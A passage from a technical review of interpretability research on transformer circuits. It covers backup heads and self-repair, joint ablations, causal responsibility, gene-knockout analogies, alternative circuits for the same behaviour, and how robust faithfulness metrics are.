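| Correlation of output size with the name movers | Intact | 0.93 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |
| Attention to the right name | Intact | 0.96 |

The main comparison, 0.941 against 0.665, understates how informative the intact model is. Checking which heads are active at the same time as the name movers scores 0.93. Checking which heads attend to "Mary" scores higher, but this requires knowing what a name mover does. The impossibility proof applies only to scores that are based on each component separately, and only when the backups are perfectly dormant. GPT-2's backup heads are not perfectly dormant and leave many traces in the intact model.

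When only eight of 141 heads count as correct, a ranking can also have an ROC-AUC of 0.941 and still place many incorrect heads near the top. The top eight heads here include four of the known backups, and the top 20 include about six.

A second test, a variant of the completeness test, compares how much the whole model and a proposed circuit each lose when the name movers are removed. The difference, called incompleteness, was 0.47 for a circuit without backups. Adding the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation reduced it to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave about 0.50. A cruder method, adding the eight heads whose ablation had the largest effect once the name movers were gone, reduced it further, to 0.18. Only one of those eight was a known backup, so low incompleteness apparently doesn't show that a circuit contains the right heads.

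The list of known backups may be too short. When the name movers were removed, the combined contribution of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 logits to +0.39. That gain of 1.16 is slightly more than the 1.11 gained by the eight known backups. Part of it comes from the negative name movers subtracting less, but the eight backups still account for only about half of the heads' response. Gong and colleagues used a gradient-based score to choose eight heads, none of which was on the list, and froze them at their outputs from the intact model. The gap fell by a further 1.36 logits, more than twice the loss from freezing the known backups.

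The biggest practical limitation of conditional co-ablation is that someone has to supply S. The method can extend a circuit that is already mostly right, but it can't find one from scratch. When Gong and colleagues added one unrelated head to the three name movers, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.92, and with four it fell to 0.74.

### Removing groups of heads in other models

A more direct approach is to remove whole groups of heads, but GPT-2 Small's 144 heads have far too many subsets to try them all. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) chose groups from the model's weights. (This is not the Wang who co-wrote the IOI circuit paper.) He calculated how closely what each head writes aligns with what each later head reads, linked the strongly aligned pairs, and divided the resulting network into communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's strongest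 induction heads.

Wang then tested copying by giving the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and measuring how much better it predicted the repeat. The figures below are the percentage of that improvement lost under mean ablation. Of the five strongest induction heads, the second column includes only those inside the community, so that it doesn't overlap with the third.

| Model | Induction heads | Rest of the community | Sum | Whole community |
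|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 60.8 | 72.9 | 133.7 | 94.7 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4.7 | 75.4 | 80.1 | 93.4 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.0 | 102.0 | 103.0 | 108.5 |
| Pythia 160M | 18.5 | 92.1 | 110.6 | 86.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 35.7 | 96.9 | 132.6 | 97.1 |

Wang also tested GPT-Neo, but removing random heads there destroyed most of the copying too, so he treats that model as a caveat.

GPT-2 Medium fits the OR pattern. Its five strongest induction heads seem almost irrelevant when removed alone, but removing them along with the rest of the community causes a loss 13 points larger than the sum of the two separate losses. In GPT-2 Large, the combined loss also exceeds the sum, but this result is weaker because the community contains a quarter of the model's heads, and removing the same number of random heads already causes a loss of over 20%.

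In the other three models, removing both parts together causes a smaller loss than the sum of the losses from removing each alone. This is partly because a model can't lose much more than 100% of its copying, so if removing either part destroys most of it, the joint loss can't reach the sum. GPT-2 Small probably also has a real AND relation, where copying requires both parts, since induction heads depend on what the previous token heads write.

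Wang nevertheless describes removing GPT-2 Small's whole community as destroying far more than removing its parts, and this is true when the community is divided into three. Removing the main previous token head causes a 1.9% loss, removing the induction heads causes a 60.8% loss, and removing the 24 remaining heads causes a 13.5% loss. These sum to 76.2%, while removing all 30 heads together causes a 94.7% loss. The whole exceeds the sum because the previous token head and the other 24 are strongly redundant with each other: removing them together causes a 72.9% loss, almost five times the sum of their separate losses. If those 25 heads are counted as one part, the loss from removing the whole community is smaller than the sum of the two parts. Whether the heads appear redundant therefore depends on how they are divided, and a large community can contain both OR and AND relations.

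Removing one component at a time can also mislead when the answer changes only after enough components are gone. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models pictures such as a blue strawberry and asked what colour strawberries usually are. They identified a small set of heads that help the model answer "red" from memory. When they zero-ablated the whole set, the answer often flipped to "blue". In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-VL, removing a single head was not enough to flip 85.5% of these answers, whichever head they chose. In the 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma, the figure was 35.3%, and removing one particular head flipped well over half of all the answers.

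The cases that Lietzow and colleagues call compensated can occur without any compensation. Suppose five heads each add 1 logit to "red" and everything else favours "blue" by 2.5, so "red" leads by 2.5. Removing any one head leaves a lead of 1.5, so the answer stays the same, but removing all five flips it. The heads' contributions simply add, and the model chooses the answer with the highest score. Lietzow and colleagues found that single ablations reduced the lead of "red" by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, as one would expect from additive heads. The two percentages could therefore reflect how evenly contributions are distributed within each model. Measuring how the logits change when several components are removed together would show whether the model also has backups.

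### When the joint effect falls short

Adding up the effects of single removals can overstate the effect of removing the same components together. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied Geneformer, a transformer that takes the genes of a single cell as its tokens. He ablated features in one layer, mostly in sets related to the same biological process, and measured the effect on features in a later layer. Removing two features together had, on average, 0.74 times the summed effect of removing each alone. For three features, the ratio was 0.59. Of 5,000 measured effects, 94% were smaller than the sum and only seven were larger.

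Kendiukhov concludes that the model is massively redundant and contains no gates that need several features at once. According to the table of gates, this conclusion should be reversed. Removing redundant inputs together causes a larger loss than the sum of their individual losses, while removing inputs that are all needed causes a smaller one. The confusion is understandable, because the joint effect of redundant inputs does fall short of the sum when they are added, but these experiments removed them.

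The ratios fit a mild version of an AND gate quite well, in which each ablation removes half of the remaining signal. Strict AND gates would give 0.5 for pairs and 0.33 for triplets. Under the milder rule, one ablation removes 0.5, two remove 0.75 and three remove 0.875, so the ratios are 0.75/1 = 0.75 for pairs and 0.875/1.5 = 0.58 for triplets. For triplets from a single process, Kendiukhov measured a pairwise ratio of 0.75 and a three-way ratio of 0.59. He takes the lower three-way ratio as a sign that redundancy deepens as one removes more features, but the halving rule predicts it from the pairwise ratio.

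Saturation is another possible explanation. If the first ablation has already silenced a later feature, the second can't silence it further. In either case, the two ablations cause overlapping damage, which can happen even if the model has no spare capacity. The experiments give no evidence that one feature could do another's job.

### Did the name movers cause the answer?

A component may have caused an output even if removing it changes nothing. Philosophers and lawyers have long struggled with the same problem. The usual legal test for causation, the but-for test, is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy broke the bottle, but her throw fails the but-for test because the bottle would have broken without it.

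*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) gives a definition that handles such cases. Roughly, an event caused an outcome if the outcome depends on it once we hold certain other facts fixed. Billy's stone did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw was a cause.

The same method works for the dormant backup above. We can write its contribution as a separate variable, c = (1 − q)a, so that the bracket becomes q + c. In the intact model, q is 1 and c is 0. If we hold c at 0 and set q to 0, the bracket falls to 0, so the main component was a cause. The backup was not a cause, because its contribution was already 0. This answer depends on having a separate variable for the backup's contribution. With only q and a as variables, the formula is an ordinary OR, and the definition can't distinguish the two components.

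Keeping components at their original outputs is easy in a transformer, since every head's contribution is a separate term in the residual stream. Path patching and the direct effect already apply this idea. It remains unclear how many components to keep fixed. Removing the name movers reduces the gap between the names by 0.28 logits if everything else can respond, and by about 0.85 if the eight known backups stay at their original outputs. The name movers' own direct contribution is 2.52, so the model would lose roughly that much if nothing could respond. The definition requires only one suitable choice of what to hold fixed, so it can establish that the name movers were a cause but not which of these numbers measures their importance.

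Copies that are all active at once are harder to handle. If two identical heads both write the answer, removing one while holding the other at its actual value changes nothing. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition of causation also allows some departures from what actually happened, so we can switch one copy off and see that the answer now depends on the other. Each copy then counts as a cause. Halpern's 2015 version allows only actual values, so the cause is the two copies together.

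Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this into a number. A component's responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables we would have to change before the outcome depends on the component. A name mover set with a waiting backup has responsibility 1, since holding the backup at its actual value changes nothing. If n identical copies are active, we must switch off n − 1 of them before the last one matters, so each has responsibility 1/n. In the strawberry example with five additive heads, we would have to remove two before a third could flip the answer, so each has responsibility 1/3. Every one of these heads would score zero in a single-ablation test that counted flipped answers.

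Responsibility doesn't shorten the search, because finding k can mean trying many combinations of components. It also counts components regardless of how much each contributes, so a head that supplies 1.7 logits can get the same score as one that supplies 0.2.

### Gene knockouts

Biologists met this problem when they began deleting single genes and often found that the animal seemed fine. For example, mice without myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle, can live and exercise more or less normally. Gödecke, Flögel and colleagues (1999), in *Disruption of myoglobin in mice induces multiple compensatory mechanisms*, found that these mice had denser capillaries and more blood flow in their hearts. Such changes help compensate for the missing protein, so the animals' apparent health doesn't show that myoglobin does nothing.

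Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, distinguish two ways an organism can tolerate such a loss. Redundancy, in their usage, means having several identical parts. Degeneracy means that structurally different parts can do the same job, and they argue that it is found throughout biology, from the genetic code to the immune system. Unlike identical parts, these parts can also do different jobs in other circumstances. GPT-2's backup heads are degenerate in this sense, because they have their own weights and behave in several different ways in the intact model.

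In *Unsimple Truths* (2009), the philosopher Sandra Mitchell argues that gene knockout experiments assume one can remove a cause and leave the others working as before. If the network reorganises in response, a normal-looking animal is evidence about the reorganised network, and we cannot infer that the gene had no role in the original one. The same applies to an ablated model, although its weights stay the same and all the reorganising happens within one forward pass.

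Biologists deal with this in a few ways, most obviously by deleting genes in pairs. If a cell survives losing either gene but dies without both, geneticists call the pair synthetically lethal, as with the OR gate. If the second deletion adds little to the first, the genes often act in the same pathway, as with AND. Because yeast is easy to work with, Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues could build more than 23 million double mutants for *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* (2016). They found about 550,000 pairs that did worse than expected and 350,000 that did better.

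Geneticists usually calculate the expected joint effect by multiplying rather than adding. If one deletion leaves a cell growing at 80% of its normal rate and another leaves it at 50%, they expect 40% from the two together. By that convention, features don't interact if removing each one halves the remaining signal, so a yeast geneticist might see neither redundancy nor an AND gate in the Geneformer ratios. Language model researchers mostly compare joint effects with the sum of the individual effects. This makes sense for logits, where contributions add, but less so for probabilities or for a percentage of copying ability.

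Another approach is to remove the gene's product quickly, before the organism can adjust. Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, compared this with mutating the gene in zebrafish. Blocking the product of a gene called *egfl7* caused severe blood vessel defects, while fish with a mutated *egfl7* were mostly normal. Related genes had become more active in the mutants, but not in the fish with the blocked product.

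Removing a component quickly doesn't avoid compensation in a transformer, because later layers adjust within the same run. Researchers have to prevent this by freezing the later components at their original outputs. They can freeze any selection of components and repeat the experiment on the same input, which gives them far more control than biologists have in zebrafish experiments.

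## Several different circuits for the same behaviour

Backup heads in GPT-2 Small can take over the stage of a circuit that writes the answer. Researchers have since looked for whole alternative circuits that can each produce the same behaviour while sharing little with the others. Such circuits are easy to find, but it is much less clear that a model uses more than one of them.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

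Language models have too many possible circuits to check them all, so for *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data determine a single setting of its parameters. By analogy, they call an explanation of a behaviour identifiable if it is the only one that meets the standards of interpretability research.

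One of their networks has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried to explain it in two ways.

One way to explain a network's behaviour is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues enumerated a network's subnetworks and kept those that computed XOR on their own. They then looked for ways to read each subnetwork's neurons as logic gates, requiring the gates' values to depend on one another in the same way as the neurons' activations. They found many circuits that computed XOR perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each.

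The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that hold its intermediate values. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", which have different intermediate steps. To test for a match, Méloux and colleagues replaced neurons' activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. Two candidate algorithms matched perfectly, each in several places in the network.

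These explanations conflict, since they attribute different internal steps to the same network. But XOR is an easy test because it has only four possible inputs, so some subnetworks may produce all four correct outputs by chance. A circuit for a language task has to work on many more inputs, which should rule out more candidates, but a language model also contains far more candidates.

### A search that avoids its own earlier answers

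Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternatives in GPT-2 Small. (This is not the Chen who sorted edges into AND, OR and additive gates.) Their method gives each of the model's roughly 32,500 edges an adjustable number l. A function σ squeezes this number into the range from 0 to 1, and after adding some random noise, the method keeps the edge if the result is above 0.5. Every other edge carries zeros. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the edges' numbers to minimise

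loss = fidelity + λ₁ · sparsity + λ₂ · completeness + λ₃ · overlap

The fidelity term is low when the kept edges do the task. The sparsity term is the average of σ(l) over all edges, so it favours small subgraphs. The completeness term favours subgraphs whose removal leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task. The overlap term is what Chen and colleagues added:

overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(l), summed over the edges of an earlier subgraph

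where |E| is the number of edges in the model. An edge that an earlier run selected now costs more than a fresh one. The search can still reuse it, but only if it is worth the extra cost.

On the IOI task, this produced two subgraphs, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289, each about 4% of the model. Each scored the right name above the wrong one every time, even with everything else in the model zeroed. They share 96 of the 2,351 edges found in either subgraph (4.1%), while two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Pairs for eight other tasks, mostly on grammatical agreement, overlapped by 5% to 11% and scored at least 91%. Even without the penalty, two IOI runs with different random starts overlapped by only 18.5%.

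The subgraphs look more alike if we compare components instead of edges. A and B share 64% of the components that either one uses, so they differ mainly in how those components are connected. But each includes around 70% of the model's components, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 54%. Neither subgraph is a small set of components like the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified.

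The accuracy figures record only which name scores higher, so a subgraph that separates the names by 0.01 logits counts as fully correct, although the intact model separates them by 3.56 on average. With a second search method, edge pruning, the least similar pair of subgraphs overlapped by 6.4% when they only had to get the name right, and by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Chen and colleagues think the stricter target only makes the method look stable, because the method then keeps edges that have nothing to do with the task. But it could equally be that choosing between two names is too loose a target to determine a circuit.

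### What twenty searches have in common

Chen and colleagues then ran the penalised search 20 times on the IOI task. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one subgraph, only 11 appeared in every subgraph. They conclude that repeated searches do not converge on a common core.

Their own results strongly suggest that the 20 sets share a common core. The ratio of the intersection to the union would be tiny in almost any case, because adding sets can only shrink the intersection and grow the union. Twenty random sets of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common, but these share 11. With everything except those 11 edges zeroed, the model still picks the right name more than 90% of the time.

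Chen and colleagues reduced these 11 edges to three, which score 86.7% alone. They run from the input to the first MLP, from there to head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. Removing any one of them from the intact model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so no single edge is indispensable. But removing any two lowers it to about 31%, which means that the model usually prefers the wrong name. Chen and colleagues emphasise the first result. Since single removals can make an essential group look dispensable, the second is more informative. (It is also puzzling. Once head 10.7 is cut off from the output, it can act only through the last few components, so cutting one of its inputs as well should hardly matter.)

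When Chen and colleagues excluded all three edges, the search no longer found subgraphs that scored above 80% on the IOI task. It found them again once they split the sentences by the order of the names. However, the split makes the task easier, because the right answer is always the first name in the sentence in one half, as in the Mary-and-John example, and always the second in the other. A subgraph could do well on either half by always choosing the name in the same position, without detecting which name is repeated.

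The three-edge subgraph is also odd because it includes head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, which normally lowers the logit of "Mary". It is unclear how this head could produce the right answer alone.

The wiring suggests an untested explanation. An attention head uses its queries and keys to determine where it attends, and its values to determine what it copies. The second of the three edges leads only to the values. With no information about where to attend, the head should attend equally to every position and lower each name's score in proportion to how often the name occurs. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" ends up with the higher score. If this is right, the subgraph solves the task by counting names, using a head that opposes the right answer in the intact model. Removing the other edges would then have created this mechanism.

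### Do alternatives have to exist?

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that a large model must contain alternative circuits. They assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to the output, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. If there are enough possible circuits, some must have nearly equal effects.

For example, take 20 edges that each add between 0 and 1 logit. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten of them, and every sum lies between 0 and 10. If we divide that range into 1,000 bins of width 0.01, each bin holds about 185 circuits on average, and circuits in the same bin agree to within 0.01 logits. In general, two circuits of s edges must agree to within a tolerance δ if

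(number of ways to choose s edges from E) > (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ

where E is the number of edges in the model, B is the most that any edge contributes, and D is how many output values the circuits have to match across all prompts. The left side counts circuits and the right side counts bins. A further step gives low overlap. If a bin holds more circuits than could all overlap heavily with any one of them, it must contain a pair that overlaps little.

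The guarantee weakens as the exponent D grows. If the circuits in the example also have to match on a second prompt, there are a million bins for 184,756 circuits, and the guarantee no longer holds. The proof counts each head and each MLP as one edge, so GPT-2 Small has 156 edges and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. The right side is at least 2ᴰ, so the guarantee fails once the circuits have to match 156 values, or one value on each of 156 prompts. Counting all 32,500 edges would raise this limit but not remove it.

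The argument also has a gap, because two circuits in the same bin agree with each other but could both disagree with the full model. The proof avoids this by assuming that every circuit's output stays close to the full model's, which is most of what it needs to show. It also assumes that the effects of edges are roughly additive even when a circuit deletes most of the model, and self-repair is a good reason to doubt that. The argument makes alternative circuits plausible, but the evidence for them comes from the experiments.

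### Alone and inside the intact model

The most revealing result in those experiments is the model's accuracy without a subgraph. Removing A leaves about 31,300 edges, including 1,193 of B's 1,289. B alone is right every time, but this remainder, which contains nearly all of B, is right only 46.2% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. Removing B leaves 1,062 of A's 1,158 edges, and accuracy is 45.8%.

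The 96 shared edges could explain this. When Chen and colleagues deleted the three core edges from the subgraphs they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, so these subgraphs seem to depend heavily on a few common edges. If so, the 4.1% overlap understates what A and B have in common, because it counts all edges equally, regardless of their importance.

Another possibility is interference from the rest of the model. B works when everything else is set to zero, but in the intact model some 30,000 other edges are active, and other components may push the output away from the right answer or change the inputs B relies on. A subgraph that succeeds alone may therefore do something quite different, or nothing useful, inside the intact model.

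The search's completeness term favours subgraphs whose removal breaks the rest of the model, so a low score for the remainder is partly a result of the search itself.

Chen and colleagues argue that their subgraphs differ from backup heads because they are all present and active when the model runs normally, but the experiments do not establish this. Running a subgraph with everything else set to zero shows that the model could be cut down to that subgraph and still produce the behaviour. There are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose 1,158 edges from the whole graph, and a gradient-descent search might find a set that produces the behaviour even if the intact model produces it by other means.

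One control that would help to separate these cases is to remove from the intact model only the edges that A does not share with B. If B is a working second mechanism, the model should still do the task. The model should also still do the task after losing only the edges that B does not share with A, but removing both sets together should cause a much larger loss than removing either alone, which is the OR pattern.

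The other control is to run the same search for a behaviour the model lacks, such as preferring the repeated name, or on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. If the search finds equally small and accurate subgraphs there, its success on the IOI task is little evidence of a mechanism in the model. Chen and colleagues report neither control.

### Different edges, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues, in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, interpret structural differences in nearly the opposite way, although the two papers share an author, Jingcheng Niu. They studied copying in five Pythia models. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and the first five again, after which the model should predict the target. Four conditions each used words from a different frequency range, and a fifth mixed all four. Running ACDC on three fresh samples for each condition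 in each model gave 75 circuits.

In the table, overlap is the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number of edges in at least one of them. The fourth column gives the accuracy of the edges found in all five conditions, as a percentage of the full circuit's accuracy.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same frequency range | Overlap, different ranges | Accuracy of edges found in all conditions | Benefit that carries over to other ranges |
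|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 71% | 81% |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 67% | 93% |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 53% | 96% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 45% | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 14% | 97% |

Circuits for words from different frequency ranges overlap slightly less than circuits for words from the same range. Someone who compared only the edges might conclude that the models have partly separate circuits for rare and common words.

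The last column shows a test of this idea. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges that appeared in only one condition and added them to the edges found in all five. Edges specialised for rare words should help little with common ones, but the added edges raised accuracy on other frequency ranges by 81% to 97% as much as on the range where they were found.

The edges found in at least three of the five conditions were almost sufficient. In the four models above 70 million parameters, they closed at least 99% of the performance gap between the edges shared by all five conditions and the complete circuit. An edge can belong to this majority core and still be missing from two of the conditions. In the largest model, the edges common to all five recovered only 14% of the circuit's accuracy.

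Previous token heads and induction heads, which are known to perform copying, mostly belong to the fully shared part. Around nine in ten of the edges specific to one condition appeared in only one of the three runs. ACDC selects among many edges that barely matter, so small differences between prompts can change which ones it selects. In a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement, the circuits also had different edges but worked nearly as well across frequency ranges.

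To find out whether these tests could distinguish two different mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task in which a cue at the start of the prompt determines whether to copy a word from the prompt or give an answer from a memorised table. In six models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

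The transfer test is a good control for two mechanisms that follow different rules, but it does not cover two that follow the same rule, which is what Chen and colleagues claim to have found. Two independent copying circuits would each work on any words, so both would pass the test. Bayat Makou and colleagues accept that their results are compatible with several independent pathways, and that researchers would need to ablate several circuits to find out. The singular "mechanism" in their title therefore goes somewhat beyond the evidence. However, removing any one of the 75 circuits left at most one right answer in 225 prompts, which makes a fully separate second pathway unlikely.

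Whether two circuits look different also depends on how researchers run them. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge, so it includes many connections that the search rejected. In the largest Pythia model, the edges found in all five conditions produced the right answer about 12% of the time at edge level and about 97% at source level. A researcher using source-level evaluation would think this small set was nearly a complete circuit. The GPT-2 subgraphs A and B would also look much more alike at source level, because they share so many components.

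### Circuits that fail on different prompts

If many circuits describe one mechanism, we might expect them to get the same prompts right and wrong. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested this on the IOI task in GPT-2 Small. The test was motivated by the European Union's AI Act, which requires technical documentation of how high-risk systems work. A circuit is weak evidence of how a system works if two competent analysts would document different ones.

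Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings from published work, including the search objective, ablation, corrupted prompts and metric. Of these, 7,561 returned a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. Even their rough location varied, with 48% of the circuits lying mainly in early layers and 44% mainly in late ones.

In 60% of comparisons between two circuits on the same prompt, both were right or both were wrong. Circuits with unrelated errors would also match fairly often, so Cohen's kappa was used to correct for chance agreement. It was 0.015, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

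However, many of the circuits barely do the task. A third have only ten edges, and accuracy ranges from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size. Circuits that perform near chance are not evidence of separate mechanisms.

The accurate circuits are a better test. Agreement rises to 92% at the sizes where circuits do best, but kappa stays below 0.05, so their few errors mostly fall on different prompts. This is only weak evidence that the circuits use different mechanisms. If two circuits each fail on a random 5% of prompts, they agree on 90.5% of prompts and kappa is zero, even if both reach their correct answers in the same way.

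The same calculation applies to the results of Bayat Makou and colleagues. They report that pairs of circuits agree on 78% to 93% of prompts in models with more than 70 million parameters. These circuits average 88% to 96% accuracy, so they would agree on about 79% to 92% of prompts if their errors were unrelated. The two studies' prompt-by-prompt results may be similar, even though their conclusions are opposite.

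### More alternatives when the model is unsure

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied how three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those recorded when the model was asked only who the main character is. This usually made the model prefer "Simba". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

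The full set flipped the answer in 28 cases. In 17 of them, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could flip it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer had led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had led by more. Yavuz chose the 4-logit boundary after seeing some of the results, and several questions recur across models, so the pattern is only suggestive.

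Simple addition could produce it. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 0.5 logits. If the lead is 2 logits, any five neurons can flip the answer, and the 12 include two separate sets of five. If the lead is 4 logits, it takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. The neurons are the same in both cases, and only the lead differs. The effects Yavuz measured were roughly additive.

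These are sets of neurons that change an answer, rather than circuits that produce one. But subgraphs that only have to rank the right name above the alternatives must also meet a threshold, and more subgraphs qualify when that threshold is low.

### Removing a circuit and searching again

The most direct way to look for a second circuit is to delete the first and repeat the search. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, did this for a behaviour that depends on whether a noun refers to a person or a thing. For example, a noun like "engineer" fits after "The bridge was inspected by the", while one like "storm" fits after "The bridge was flooded by the". Punzo and colleagues compared the average logit of several hundred nouns for people with that of several hundred inanimate nouns.

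Punzo and colleagues studied GPT-2 Small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. In each model, they found a circuit that recovered 85% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt. The circuit used 1.7% of the edges in Qwen and 7% to 13% in the others. Circuits found from three samples of prompts overlapped by at least 80%. Removing just the 20 highest-ranked edges left less than a tenth of the difference, while removing other sets of 20 did far less damage. The researchers then deleted either these 20 edges or the whole circuit and searched again, but found no strong backup circuit in any of the four models.

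The search method probably explains some of this. It keeps the edges with the highest gradient-based scores, so similar prompts should produce similar circuits. These scores can also miss dormant backups. A search that optimises the whole combination of edges, like the one Chen and colleagues used, might find a working subgraph among the remaining edges.

But that search also failed on the full IOI task when it could not use the three core edges. A penalty on reused edges still lets a search keep the few that matter most, and both teams had much less success when they ruled those edges out completely. Most edges in a discovered circuit therefore seem to be replaceable, but a few are not. This is good evidence against treating one list of edges as the only correct description, but much weaker evidence that a model contains several independent circuits for one behaviour.

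The irreplaceable edges may not be specific to the behaviour, though. One of the highest-ranked edges in the animacy circuits runs from the input to the first MLP. It is also one of the three edges that Chen and colleagues isolated for the IOI task. If many behaviours rely on an edge like this, deleting it could disable several circuits at once, and a second search would find nothing even if the later layers contained alternatives. GPT-2 Small can do the IOI task without this edge, so not every behaviour depends on it. Testing the model on unrelated tasks after removing the 20 animacy edges would show how much of the damage is specific to animacy.

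## How much of a model's behaviour circuits recover

A circuit can account for most of what a model does on a task even if other circuits could do the same. Researchers usually report this share as a single percentage. The best-known figure is the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for their circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small.

### From 3.56 logits to 87%

On average, the whole model scores the right name 3.56 logits above the wrong one. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, the gap fell to 3.10 logits, so the circuit recovers 87% of the whole model's gap.

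This figure covers a narrow set of templated sentences and only the attention heads. Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running, so the circuit's measured performance includes whatever the MLPs contribute.

An average can also hide large errors that cancel out. Suppose the model separates the names by 3.56 logits on each of two prompts, and the circuit separates them by 6.70 on the first and by −0.50 on the second. The circuit's average is 3.10, so it scores 87%, but its separation is almost twice the model's on the first prompt, and it gets the second prompt wrong.

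Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the same circuit on individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores get that extreme when the full model barely favours one name over the other, because the percentage then has a tiny denominator.

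For the same reason, the score also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. If the model's gaps on two prompts are 4 and 0.1 and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5, dividing the circuit's average gap by the model's gives 85%, while averaging the two percentages gives 288%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, while Miller and colleagues averaged the percentages and got much higher scores.

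### The score depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues then varied the ablation while keeping the circuit the same. The score rose when they ablated edges instead of whole heads, or averaged over a larger reference set. It fell when they used resample ablation, or ablated at every token position instead of only the positions outside the circuit. Ablating edges at specific positions arguably fits the proposed circuit best, and it gave a median score well over 100%. This means the circuit separated the names by more than the whole model did, presumably because the ablation also removed components that oppose the right name.

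Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer built to output the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same in every prompt. The edge therefore looks useless under resample ablation, which leaves this information intact, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. ACDC had seemed to do badly on such models with corrupted activations because the reference circuit listed the edges needed under zero ablation. Once Miller and colleagues corrected the reference circuit, ACDC recovered it perfectly.

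Scores still depend on the ablation method. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored the 26 heads again, this time subtracting an empty circuit's score from both the circuit's score and the model's. The result was 0.956 with mean ablation, 0.906 with optimal ablation and 0.644 with resample ablation. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), switching to mean ablation reduced the accuracy of circuits for completing Python documentation to zero in two newer models, while a third model's circuit for the same task still scored 0.92.

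Some comparisons are more stable than the scores themselves. Gong and colleagues repeated their search for GPT-2's backup heads with four kinds of ablation, and their conditional ranking had an ROC-AUC between 0.941 and 0.974 every time. But *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found pairs of equal-sized circuits in which the more faithful circuit did worse on new prompts. In one setting with zero ablation, choosing the more faithful circuit from such a pair lowered performance by 11.75 percentage points on average.

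### Formal tests of six circuits

A percentage also needs a standard of comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a circuit into three statistical tests:

- *Equivalence*: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the model as the reverse. They allowed a tolerance of 0.1, so the circuit has to win on 40% to 60% of prompts.
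- *Independence*: once the circuit is gone, the score of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the score of the full model.
- *Minimality*: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

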